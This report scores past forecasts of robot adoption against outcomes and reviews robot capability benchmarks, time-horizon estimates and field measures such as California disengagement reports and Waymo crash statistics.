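In October 2004, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) and the IFR predicted that 4.1 million domestic robots would be in use by the end of 2007, CBS News reported. The *IFR/UNECE 2004 World Robotics survey* (2005) put the number in use at just over 600,000, so the forecast implied an almost sevenfold increase in four years. A year later the number had passed one million, according to UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005).

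The 2004 forecast of 4.1 million household robots is hard to check exactly, because the IFR's household figures now cover sales rather than the number of robots in use. But the general prediction, that household robots would go from a curiosity to selling in the millions, was right. In 2016 the IFR expected 31 million of them between 2016 and 2019 (*31 million robots helping in households worldwide by 2019*, 2016). Suppliers sold 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025 alone. Dismissing the 2004 forecast as hype, after what happened to industrial robots in the 1980s, would have been a bigger mistake than believing it.

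The most important difference is probably that the buyer of a robot vacuum cleaner can use it straight out of the box. Nobody has to build a fixture, put up a fence or write a program, so falling prices lead almost directly to more sales.

### The right growth rate in the wrong countries

In February 2015, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) forecast in *Takeoff in Robotics Will Power the Next Productivity Surge in Manufacturing* that growth in robot investment would rise from 2% or 3% a year to about 10% for the next decade. According to Futurism's *A New Report by BCG Predicts the Startling Pace of Automation*, BCG also said that robots were doing only 10% of the factory work that machines could do and would be doing more than 23% by 2025.

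The growth rate forecast was good. Installations rose 9% a year between 2015 and 2025. Spending probably rose a little more slowly, since the average robot became cheaper.

BCG's headline forecast about factory work can't be checked, because nobody measures what share of the tasks robots do. BCG also forecast that robots would make labour costs in the largest exporting countries 16% lower in 2025. That can't be checked either, because it would require knowing what costs would have been without the robots.

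BCG's country forecasts can be scored, and they were poor. The consulting news site Consultancy.uk gives them in *Robots will perform 25% of industrial work by 2025*:

| Country | BCG's forecast share for 2025 | Actual share of installations in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | slightly above 20% | 59% |
| United States | almost 20% | 6% |
| Japan | more than 10% | 6% |
| Germany | more than 10% | 4% |
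| South Korea | almost 5% | 5% |

The result is little better if BCG meant shares of the working stock, since China had about 43% of that at the end of 2024. BCG reasoned that robots were becoming cheaper relative to workers, and expected them to cut labour costs by 22% in the United States and 18% in China. On that logic, adoption in America should have sped up. But lower labour costs lead to robot purchases only if companies are building or refitting factories, and over that decade China was where the car and electronics industries expanded. The world total came out right because China's growth made up for the growth that did not happen in America, Japan and Germany.

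### Twenty million robots by 2030

Oxford Economics' *How Robots Change the World* (2019) predicted that the world's robot stock would grow from 2.25 million to as many as 20 million by 2030, with 14 million of them in China. The firm said the stock had tripled over the previous two decades, which is growth of about 6% a year, while the new forecast required about 20% a year. Installations had been growing at close to that rate since 2013, so the forecast looks like a ten-year extension of a boom that had just ended.

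The stock of robots was 5 million at the end of 2025. If installations follow the IFR's forecasts to 2029 and keep growing at the same pace in 2030, the stock will be about 7.3 million at the end of 2030. Even if robots last fifteen years instead of twelve, it would reach only 8.4 million. To reach 20 million, factories would have to install about 3.3 million robots a year from 2026 to 2030, more than five times the 2025 figure. China had at most 2.38 million robots at the end of 2025, a sixth of the number forecast for it.

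Oxford Economics also forecast that robots would displace 20 million factory jobs by 2030, compared with 1.7 million since 2000, according to TechRepublic's *Robots will kill 20M manufacturing jobs by 2030*. It estimated that each new robot displaces 1.6 workers on average, according to Good Morning America's *Robots could replace 20 million manufacturing jobs worldwide by 2030*. The studies of jobs give good reason to doubt that ratio, but even if it is right, the roughly five million robots added by 2030 would displace only about eight million workers.

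In *AI and robots in 2025* (December 2024), James Lambert, a director at the firm, called its prediction of rapid adoption in manufacturing "on target". He cited rising robot density and the spread of collaborative robots, but not the size of the stock. The stock was then 4.7 million, while steady growth to 20 million would have put it at nearly 7 million.

Lambert admits that the firm made one mistake, underestimating how quickly AI would mature. Even with AI's rapid progress between 2019 and 2024, the robot stock stayed far below the firm's forecast.

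### China's official targets

Governments can spend money to meet their own targets, so these targets are not pure forecasts. In the mid-2010s China aimed to produce 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020 and to have 150 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, according to an article on an LSE blog. The density target was three times the 2015 level.

Whether China met its 2020 target for robot density depends on which workforce figure is used. The IFR's *China aims for global leadership in robotics* put the 2020 density at 246, up from 49 five years earlier, which beat the target by 64%. After the IFR revised its figure for China's workforce in 2026, the 2020 density comes out at only about 78, roughly half the target.

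Growth in robot density is a fairer test, because the revision affected it much less. Density rose fivefold on the old figures, so it very probably at least tripled on the new ones. China's government aimed to double density from 2021 to 2025, and the country did so comfortably even on the new figures.

Whether China met its production target depends on whose robots count. Chinese factories installed 168,377 robots in 2020, but only 45,347 came from Chinese suppliers (Robotics & Automation News, 2022). If the government meant robots from Chinese suppliers, those suppliers fell short of the target by more than half. Their share of the home market had risen to 47% by 2023, or about 130,000 robots, so by that definition they reached the target about three years late.

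### Humanoids

Makers' targets for humanoids and analysts' forecasts of sales have been wrong in opposite directions.

Tesla's targets have been far too high. In January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the company's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year, though he thought several thousand was more likely. Counterpoint's market shares imply that Tesla delivered about 800. In October 2026 Musk said that deliveries to outside customers would start around the end of 2027 (Fred Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

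Tesla has installed most of a production line designed for a million robots a year, and Musk expects to need at least another year to reach that rate. 易 (2026) points out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that the company has not published current production, order or revenue figures for the robots. A line's design capacity is therefore as poor a guide to output as GM's plan for 14,000 robots was.

Musk's reasons for the delay show how far a demonstration is from a product. The hands have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant use. Some of the gears are not yet reliable, and the robot must not wear out after a month. Tesla also lacks training data, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks. Musk said that many impressive humanoid videos show scripted routines that would not work in the real world. *How Physical AI Is Reshaping Robotics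 Today* (BCG, 2026) similarly notes that humanoids that move gracefully can give an impression of rapid progress while their dexterity remains limited.

Sales forecasts, by contrast, have been too low. In June 2026 Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of Chinese humanoid shipments for 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000, its second increase that year (Popa, 2026, *China humanoid robot forecast doubles to 50,000*). Deutsche Bank had doubled its 2026 forecast to 50,000 a week earlier, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

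Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the year's total above 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The same number in the fourth quarter would bring the total to about 54,000, close to Morgan Stanley's and Deutsche Bank's revised forecasts but far below Bank of America's 90,000.

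As in 2025, trackers' counts for the first half of 2026 differ. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites the head of another industry body, who put Chinese shipments at more than 40,000. By that last count, China had passed Morgan Stanley's original full-year forecast by June.

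Analysts underestimated demand for humanoid robots, but most of the demand they missed was not for labour. Morgan Stanley expects half-size models such as Unitree's G1 to make up about 70% of shipments in 2026, mainly for entertainment, data collection, government projects and customer service. It cites faster commercial trials, government support and good news from parts suppliers as reasons for revising its forecast. The largest order in its report is from the State Grid power company and is worth 6.8 billion yuan (about $940 million). That order covers 8,500 robots, but only 500 are humanoids and the rest are two-armed and four-legged machines.

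Morgan Stanley expects full-size robots to make up about half of shipments in 2027 and 70% in 2028, and total shipments to reach 446,000 in 2030. That would require shipments to grow by over 70% a year from 2026, and buyers to shift from wanting robots to show, study or train to wanting robots that work. The 2026 record supports the predicted growth better than the shift in buyers, since robots that sell well as performers don't have to handle objects well.

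### Is there a base rate?

Dividing each forecast by its outcome puts these cases on one scale. A figure above one means the forecast was too high.

| Forecast | Date forecast | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US robots, Hunt and Hunt | 1990 | 1.4 to 2.7 |
| US robots, Engelberger and the expert panel | 1990 | 4.1 |
| Growth of the world robot market, BCG | 2025 | 1.1 |
| China's share of that market, BCG | 2025 | about 0.35 |
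| China's robot density, government target | 2020 | 0.6 on the first count, 1.9 on the revised one |
| World robot stock, Oxford Economics | 2030 | about 2.7, if the IFR's forecasts hold |
| Optimus robots built, Tesla's plan | 2025 | about 12 |
| Chinese humanoids, Morgan Stanley's forecast before June 2026 | 2026 | about 0.5, if the fourth quarter matches the third |

The median of this list is between one and a half and two. With so few cases, that is a rough guide at best, and it probably exaggerates the usual error, because people remember bold forecasts better than dull ones. But a forecaster with nothing else to go on could reasonably halve a published forecast of robot numbers five or more years away, while allowing perhaps a one in four chance that the outcome will exceed the original number.

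Forecasts that require a market to grow much faster than its recent trend deserve suspicion but should not be rejected automatically. Oxford Economics' forecast required growth to more than triple from its average over the previous two decades, and the robot stock will fall far short of it. BCG also forecast a sharp acceleration, and its predicted growth rate proved correct.

Long-range robot forecasts are often better treated as too early than dismissed. American robots reached the forecast levels four to fifteen years late. In the Association for Advancing Automation's *Automation Advances Expand Robot Applications* (2001), a Motoman executive recalls that sales were supposed to reach $1 billion by 1990 but got there in 1999, when they came to $1.25 billion. If the world stock of robots keeps growing 9% a year, it will reach Oxford Economics' 2030 forecast of 20 million around 2041.

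The strongest reason to distrust this base rate is that its industrial cases all involve robot arms that need expensive engineering before they can do useful work. If learned software removed most of that engineering, factory robots might spread more like robot vacuum cleaners, and forty years of robots arriving later than predicted would be a poor guide.

Forecasters in the 1980s also expected better technology, counting on machine vision and assembly robots. Much of the delay with Optimus is mechanical, involving fingers, gears and wear. Better AI would shorten the programming, but it would not by itself make a hand that lasts. Forecasters who want to set the base rate aside should therefore be able to point to robots that already do varied work with little setup and keep doing it for months.

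## Which tests would show what robots can do?

Forecasters need capability tests to tell whether robots now do varied work with little setup. Robot counts can't show this, because an arm that repeats one programmed weld and an arm that picks unfamiliar objects out of a bin each count as one robot.

### How the tests work

Researchers usually test a control model, the software that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. They set out objects, give the robot a task such as putting a cup on a shelf, and check whether it finishes within a time limit. Then they move the objects, change the lighting or swap the cup, and try again. The main result is the share of attempts that succeed. Many tests also give partial credit, so a robot that puts away three of four plates scores 0.75 instead of zero.

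Most of this testing happens in simulation, which is cheap and can restore the same scene exactly. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) ran 100 simulated household tasks ten times each on eight rented machines, which took about 20 hours and cost about $300.

Tests on real robots are much slower than tests in simulation, since a person has to put everything back after each attempt. Some laboratories run them at one site with fixed cameras and lighting. Others spread them across many sites and let people compare two models without knowing which is which.

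### Factory jobs without resets

Nearly all tests start every attempt from a tidy scene. In a factory, a part that the robot drops stays on the floor and gets in the way of the next job. Holiday Robotics built 24/7-Bench, a simulated test of this problem, and describes it in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026). The test has seven factory tasks, such as moving crates onto a conveyor, and the scene carries over from one job to the next for hours. It records completed, failed and unfinished jobs, jobs per hour, time per job, and motor energy per completed job.

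Small failure rates add up quickly when a robot has to do many jobs in a row. If each job succeeds 95% of the time and the jobs are independent, the robot finishes 20 in a row only 36% of the time. With a 99% success rate per job, it does so 82% of the time, and with a 50% rate, about one time in a million.

24/7-Bench is the test closest to the work that industrial robots do, but it has no scores yet. Holiday Robotics has tried it with scripted movements but has not compared control models on it.

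### Household tasks in simulation

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a yearly contest, hosted by Stanford University, in which a simulated two-armed robot on wheels does housework. This year's edition had 100 tasks in seven settings, and the organisers supplied 20,000 demonstrations by people steering the simulated robot (BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2026). The tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal.

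The BEHAVIOR Challenge ranks entries by Q-score, the share of a task's goal conditions that the robot meets. It also reports how often the robot finishes the whole task. The 2025 results come from the contest's *Challenge Leaderboard*, and the 2026 results come from *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* by He, Ye and colleagues (2026), who took second place.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
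| Average time for a person steering the robot | 6.6 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Time limit for the robot | 2 times the human average | 1.5 times the human average |
| Hidden test runs per task | 10 | 20 |
| Entry shown | Winner | Runner-up |
| Q-score | 0.260 | 0.615 |
| Whole task finished | 12.4% | 41.2% |

The share of whole tasks finished more than tripled in a year, even though the time limit got tighter. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because half of the 2026 tasks were new. A more cautious figure comes from Larchenko's team, which won in 2025 and came ninth in 2026. Its control model rose from 0.260 to 0.371 on the same 50 tasks. But this is the progress of one small independent team, and others improved more. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a Q-score of 0.641 and 45.4% of whole tasks finished on the contest's public test scenes.

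In November, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a simulated humanoid robot test. In the company's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose AI models steer a Unitree G1 through ten tasks. Each model practises every task five times, keeps its notes and code, and then faces ten new scenes per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 57.5.

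The results are uneven, and a forecaster who saw only the average of 71 might wrongly expect a robot that can do most of the housework. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at tasks with a toy piano and an abacus, and at fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

### Real robots and blind comparisons

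*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines simulated and real tests. In simulation, a pair of robot arms attempts 42 tabletop tasks 50 times each. The tasks cover five abilities, and the overall score is the average across them. The real tests cover 18 tasks on three types of two-armed robot, with ten attempts each. Before every attempt, staff line up the objects by overlaying a picture of the target arrangement on the live camera image. Three people who don't know which model is running then score the attempt.

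The results below, from *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), were the best in simulation in September 2026. DM0.5 was first of the 40 models in the public ranking.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed scenes and objects | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precise movements | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Remembering what happened earlier | 38.7% | 47.4% |
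| Instructions not seen in training | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

GPT-6 Astra had no robot training. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) explains that the model looked at camera images and chose one target position for the gripper at a time. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 scored only 0.9% on the same test. Progress in general-purpose AI can therefore raise robot scores suddenly, and anyone who followed only the models built for robots would have missed it. However, precision, which factories need most, hardly improved.

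Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues took a different approach with *RoboArena* (2025). Evaluators at seven universities, all using the same type of arm, chose their own tasks. A central server sent them two anonymous models, and they ran both from the same starting arrangement and recorded which did better. The researchers collected 612 comparisons of seven models this way and turned them into a ranking. The basic formula is the one that underlies chess ratings:

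chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's ability − A's ability))

If A's ability is one point higher than B's, A wins about 73% of the time. If it is two points higher, A wins about 88% of the time. Atreya and colleagues added terms for the difficulty of each task, because a task that is trivial or impossible for both models shows little about either. To check the ranking, they then tested every model on every task. RoboArena's ranking came closer to the full results than a conventional test at one site did.

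The ratings are of limited use for forecasting because they show which of two models performs better, but not whether either could do a job reliably.

### The OECD's indicators

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a broader set of scales, the AI Capability Indicators, in 2025. They cover nine human abilities, including language, vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, and level 5 is roughly equal to human ability. Experts assign the levels by reviewing existing evidence rather than running new tests.

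The OECD rated AI at level 2 in both manipulation and robotic intelligence as of late 2024, one level below its rating for language. Level 2 roughly describes robots that can handle objects of varied shape in orderly, controlled surroundings and carry out tasks with several steps where conditions are partly known in advance.

The scale is useful for comparing physical with mental abilities, and its levels describe things an employer would recognise. But it has only five levels, so it can't show progress like that made on BEHAVIOR in 2026 unless the experts decide that robots have reached a new level. Two panels might also disagree about when that happens.

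### Could robots have a time horizon?

The research organisation METR measures AI on software work with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which works as follows:

1. Estimate how long a human expert needs for each task.
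2. Have the model attempt every task.
3. Fit a curve that links the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. Read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The result is in units anyone can understand, has no ceiling as long as someone can write longer tasks, and makes trends easy to see. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR said in November 2026 that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

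A physical version would first need human times. Industrial engineers already have a way to get them, called methods-time measurement, which adds up standard times for basic movements such as reaching and grasping. *Models Matter* (2026) sets such estimates beside measured times and robot times for four hands-on tasks:

| Task | Estimated human time | Measured human time | Robot time | Robot reliability |
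|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 seconds | 65 seconds | 4 minutes 20 seconds | 100% |
| 2 | 21.5 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 minute 15 seconds | at least 98% |
| 3 | 85 seconds | 80 seconds | 5 minutes 50 seconds | 100% |
| 4 | 4.8 seconds | 5 seconds | 15 seconds | 100% |

The estimates are within about 8% of the measured times, so nobody would need to time people on every new task. The robots were very reliable over 50 to 100 repetitions, but they were three to four times slower than a person, so they would have failed all four tasks under BEHAVIOR's limit of 1.5 times the average human time. Anyone defining a physical time horizon would have to specify how much extra time a robot gets.

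Human time might also be a poor guide to how hard a task is for a robot. Putting laundry in a machine takes a person less than a minute, but no model in the Artificial Analysis test could do it. A programmed arm can routinely stack identical boxes for eight hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) left a domain out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the length of a task raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. Anyone who builds a physical version of the time-horizon measure should make the same check before publishing a trend.

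#### A rough estimate from BEHAVIOR

*Roboclock* (2026) sets time limits for robot tasks partly from documented human times, such as how long nurses take to reach an alarm. It uses these limits as pass marks and does not calculate a horizon from the human times.

BEHAVIOR has enough data for a crude estimate, since it publishes both human times and success rates. When METR has only an overall score for a test, it assumes that the curve is as steep as on its software tasks. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, or e^0.6. The formula is:

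horizon = average human time ÷ 2^(ln(failure rate ÷ success rate) ÷ 0.6)

- In 2026 the runner-up failed 58.8% of the time and succeeded 41.2% of the time. The exponent is 0.59, and 5.9 minutes ÷ 2^0.59 is about 3.9 minutes.
- In 2025 the winner failed 87.6% of the time and succeeded 12.4% of the time. The exponent is 3.26, and 6.6 minutes ÷ 2^3.26 is about 40 seconds.

That would mean the horizon doubled about every five months, but the figure depends heavily on how steeply the odds of failure are assumed to rise with task length. If doubling the length of a task multiplied those odds by 2.7 instead of 1.8, the horizons would be 4.6 and 1.7 minutes, and the doubling time would be more than eight months.

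The estimate also assumes every task is of average length, and it uses the times of people steering a robot, who are slower than people using their own hands. The models had 200 demonstrations of each task to learn from, so the estimate applies to familiar chores. It is best read as a time horizon of a few minutes in simulation.

#### Why 50% is too low

A 50% success rate can be useful for writing software, because a person can throw away a bad attempt, but a robot that breaks every second plate is worse than no robot. On the same assumed curve, the 2026 horizon shrinks from 3.9 minutes at 50% reliability to about 47 seconds at 80% and 8 seconds at 95%. The drop from 50% to 80% agrees with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% ones. A physical time horizon should therefore include at least a 95% figure, and preferably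 a 99% one, which would take hundreds of attempts at each task length to measure.

The tests should also cover many buildings with different objects, because a robot that has learned one kitchen may fail in the next. Even then, the number would not show how much of a job a robot could take over. METR (2026) warns that its own tasks are self-contained, while most human work that lasts months involves other people. A warehouse shift also involves working with other people.

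### What a forecaster needs from a test

To be useful for forecasting, a test needs room for scores to rise, results other laboratories can repeat, some connection to paid work, and several years of comparable data. No current test has all four.

| Test | Room to rise | Repeatable elsewhere | Connection to paid work | Years of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24/7-Bench | Unknown, no scores yet | Probably, as a simulation | Strong | None |
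| BEHAVIOR | Best near 45% of whole tasks | Yes, with hidden test runs | Moderate, mostly housework | Two |
| RoboDojo | Best at 22.5% in simulation | Yes, with a standard rig for real robots | Weak, short tabletop tasks | Less than one |
| AA-Robotics-Sim | Best at 71 out of 100 | One company runs it | Moderate | None |
| RoboArena | No ceiling, but relative scores | Yes, seven universities took part | Weak | One to two |
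| OECD indicators | Three levels | Depends on expert judgement | Moderate | One rating |

These tests saturate quickly. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports 95% success on RoboTwin 2.0, an older simulated test of two-armed tabletop work, which leaves almost nothing to forecast. Scores on BEHAVIOR could reach that level in two or three years if they keep rising at roughly their recent pace. The organisers would then have to make the test harder, and later scores would not be comparable with earlier ones. They handled the 2026 expansion to 100 tasks well by keeping all 50 of the old ones.

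BEHAVIOR is the best choice for now. A forecaster writing a question about it should specify the edition, task list, time limit and hidden test runs. The question should use the share of tasks fully completed instead of the Q-score, which gives partial credit for work a customer wouldn't pay for, such as a half-cooked meal. If several companies started to publish results on 24/7-Bench, it would be more useful than BEHAVIOR, because jobs per hour converts directly into money.

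### Does success in simulation carry over?

Atreya and colleagues argue that simulations copy the world imperfectly and sometimes misrepresent how models perform in it. The results in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* are consistent with this. Its control model succeeded in 94% of attempts on the simulated RoboTwin 2.0 tasks but in only 58% on 12 real tabletop tasks. The real tasks were different and may have been harder, which could explain some of the gap.

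A simulation that ranks models correctly seems good enough for choosing between them, but forecasting how soon a robot can do a job also requires simulated performance to match real performance. RoboDojo can't show how far apart the two are, because Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided matching its simulated tasks with its real ones. Running the same tasks in simulation and on real robots every year would show whether the gap is shrinking.

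Simulations can also pause while a robot's control model computes. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules allow the model one second of computing time for each simulated step of a thirtieth of a second, so the simulation may run up to 30 times slower than real time. Larchenko and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 14 difficult tasks, and it ran about 17 times slower than real time and cost tens of dollars per attempt.

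*Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) measured how much slow computing matters by testing tasks that a robot must finish quickly, such as catching a falling ruler. An agent running GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0% in real time, 23.3% when only a tenth of its computing time was counted, and 46.1% when only a hundredth was. Human operators scored 85.4% in real time. Slow computing does no harm when a robot tidies an empty room, and faster chips will help, but robots that work beside people or moving conveyors have to keep up with them.

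### Chosen tasks and repeated tries

Robot developers often choose the tasks that their robots then pass. RoboArena reduces this problem by letting evaluators choose the tasks, though they still pick ones that a single robot arm on a university table can attempt. BEHAVIOR and RoboDojo use hidden test scenes, which stop developers from tuning a model to particular arrangements, but the developers still know the tasks.

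Task selection can also bias comparisons between models. Larchenko and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 14 tasks they had picked because their own model was weak on them. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.639 and their model scored 0.108, but the gap is weak evidence of which approach is better overall.

A contest in a real home is harder to rehearse. In August 2026, 38 teams competed in a Beijing apartment at the World Humanoid Robot Games, according to *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The robots tidied a living room, folded clothes and did the laundry, and had to stop partway through to take in a parcel. If a person stepped in, the whole run counted as remote control and earned half the points. This rule is crude, but many demonstration videos don't disclose human help at all.

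Counting the best of several tries makes a robot look far better than it is. The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* succeeded at least once on 88 of BEHAVIOR's 100 tasks, but it completed only 45.4% of its attempts. BEHAVIOR's organisers now forbid teams from running the same scene repeatedly and submitting the best result. RoboDojo averages three full runs to produce a verified simulation score.

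Limits on computing are harder to enforce than limits on extra tries. On RoboLab-120, another set of simulated tasks, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 57.1% of the time with the standard computing budget and 69.2% with ten times as much. The best specialised robot model of its type succeeded 28.0% of the time. Such a score could rise from one year to the next because of a better model or a larger computing budget, so a forecast should fix the budget in advance.

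Most of these scores also ignore the damage a robot does along the way. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put Claude models in charge of a simulated robot in situations designed to provoke mistakes. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The models nearly always behaved well when they read text descriptions of the same situations, but in the simulation they often failed to understand what was around them. An employer would care about such a mistake at least as much as about a missed grasp. 24/7-Bench is unusual in recording violations alongside completed jobs.

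## Which figures from robots at work would help a forecaster?

Passing a test shows that a robot can do a job, but a customer also needs to know how long it keeps working, how often someone has to step in to help and what the work costs. Six figures from robots at work would show this. Companies hold almost all of the data and publish little of it, except for driverless cars, which American regulators require them to report on.

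### Six measures and who holds them

*Hours worked without help* is the average time a robot spends on paid work between human interventions. The average should cover every robot at a site and leave out idle time, or the maker could quote its best machine's longest run. The maker's software logs contain the figure, and the customer may have shift records.

*Intervention rate* is the number of times a person steps in, divided by the hours, miles or jobs the robot completes. The rate depends on what counts as stepping in. According to *HolidayFactory 1.0*, a robot may need another try, a different stance, an intervention or a safe stop after a failed grasp. A maker could leave safe stops out of the count, although a stopped robot is usually waiting for a person too. Steering a robot all day might count as a single intervention, so a forecaster also needs the share of working time under teleoperation,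 which makers have as well.

*Relative speed* is the time a trained person needs for a job divided by the time the robot needs. A robot that takes four minutes over a one-minute job has a relative speed of 25%. The *relative error rate* is the share of jobs the robot gets wrong divided by the share a person gets wrong on the same task. Factories usually have both figures, since they time their lines and count rejects, but they rarely publish them.

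*Set-up time* is the number of working days between giving a robot a new task and its first full shift at the speed and error rate the customer requires. Robot makers and system integrators have this figure. It would be the most direct evidence of whether learned software is removing the engineering work that has kept robots out of small plants.

*Full cost per useful hour* combines several of the other measures. A useful hour is an hour of a trained person's work that the robot saves, after subtracting the time people spend helping it:

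useful hours = hours the robot works × (relative speed − hours of human help per robot hour)

cost per useful hour = yearly cost of the robot, installation, upkeep and energy ÷ useful hours per year

In this formula, relative speed counts only jobs done correctly. The cost leaves out the helpers' wages because the formula already subtracts their time. A robot that works at 30% of human speed while someone steers it the whole time produces −0.7 useful hours for every hour it runs. It could still be worth having if the work is dangerous. Customers hold most of the data the formula needs. The closest public substitute is the hourly price of renting a robot, though a supplier with patient investors may charge less than the robot costs to run.

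*Reorder rate* is the share of sites that, within a year of finishing a trial, pay for more robots of the same kind for regular work. The count of trials must include those that ended without an announcement, and only the makers have a full list. A high reorder rate would be strong evidence, because these customers are spending money after seeing the other five figures for themselves.

### Why reports of drivers taking over failed

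For years, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report their miles and their disengagements. A disengagement happens when the autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver steps in. Claims Journal (2020) called these figures the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public, and noted that the companies doubted their value.

Miles per disengagement is meant to show how often test drivers had to take over, but companies didn't report the same events. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) made this complaint when Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, said its figure had improved from 5,600 miles to 11,000. A company could also raise its figure without improving its software by moving its tests to easy streets, and telling drivers to take over at the slightest doubt made testing safer but lowered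 the figure.

The delivery-robot maker Nuro averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, which took the fall as a bad sign for a robotaxi project with Uber and Lucid. Nuro's software may have become worse, but the company may also have moved to harder roads or given its drivers stricter instructions. Readers can't tell from the reports which of these happened.

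The reports also covered only driving under testing permits, not the cars people ride in. Companies drove more than 9 million miles under these permits in the year to November 2025, according to the state's vehicle regulator (California DMV, 2026). Waymo drove about 3.3 million of those miles. Its driverless service covered ten times that distance in California in a single quarter of 2026.

The California DMV has dropped disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary take-overs. Companies must instead report cases where a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably. They must also report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight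 and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

The new measure should be less noisy, but the companies that asked for it will decide what counts as a malfunction. If every part of a car works and it still misjudges an oncoming van, a company could argue that nothing failed. Hard braking and immobilised vehicles leave less room for judgement. Forecasters also lose a series that ran for years, so a question about miles per disengagement after 2025 may never resolve.

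### Waymo's miles and crashes

Crashes are a better measure because human drivers have them too. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and it compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
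| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the finding doesn't depend on it. The result for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers, so the exact percentage could easily change.

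*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study from outside the company, reports a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 22% of 736 crashes. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than people and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The advantage was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did 4% worse.

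IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report their crashes but not their miles driven, and only Waymo reports its miles voluntarily. Cruise had 50 crashes serious enough to count, but without its mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether that is many or few. Robot makers that announce how many parts their machines have moved do the opposite, publishing the work done but not the failures.

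### Did Waymo's output grow?

California's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, requires operators to report each vehicle's mileage every quarter, according to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*. In CPUC (2024), the commission added a requirement to report cars that get stuck. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives the results for the third quarter of 2026. Some second-quarter figures in the table are calculated from the growth rates he reports.

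| Waymo in California | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | about 28.2 million | 33.3 million | +18% |
| Rides | about 4.2 million | 4.08 million | −3% |
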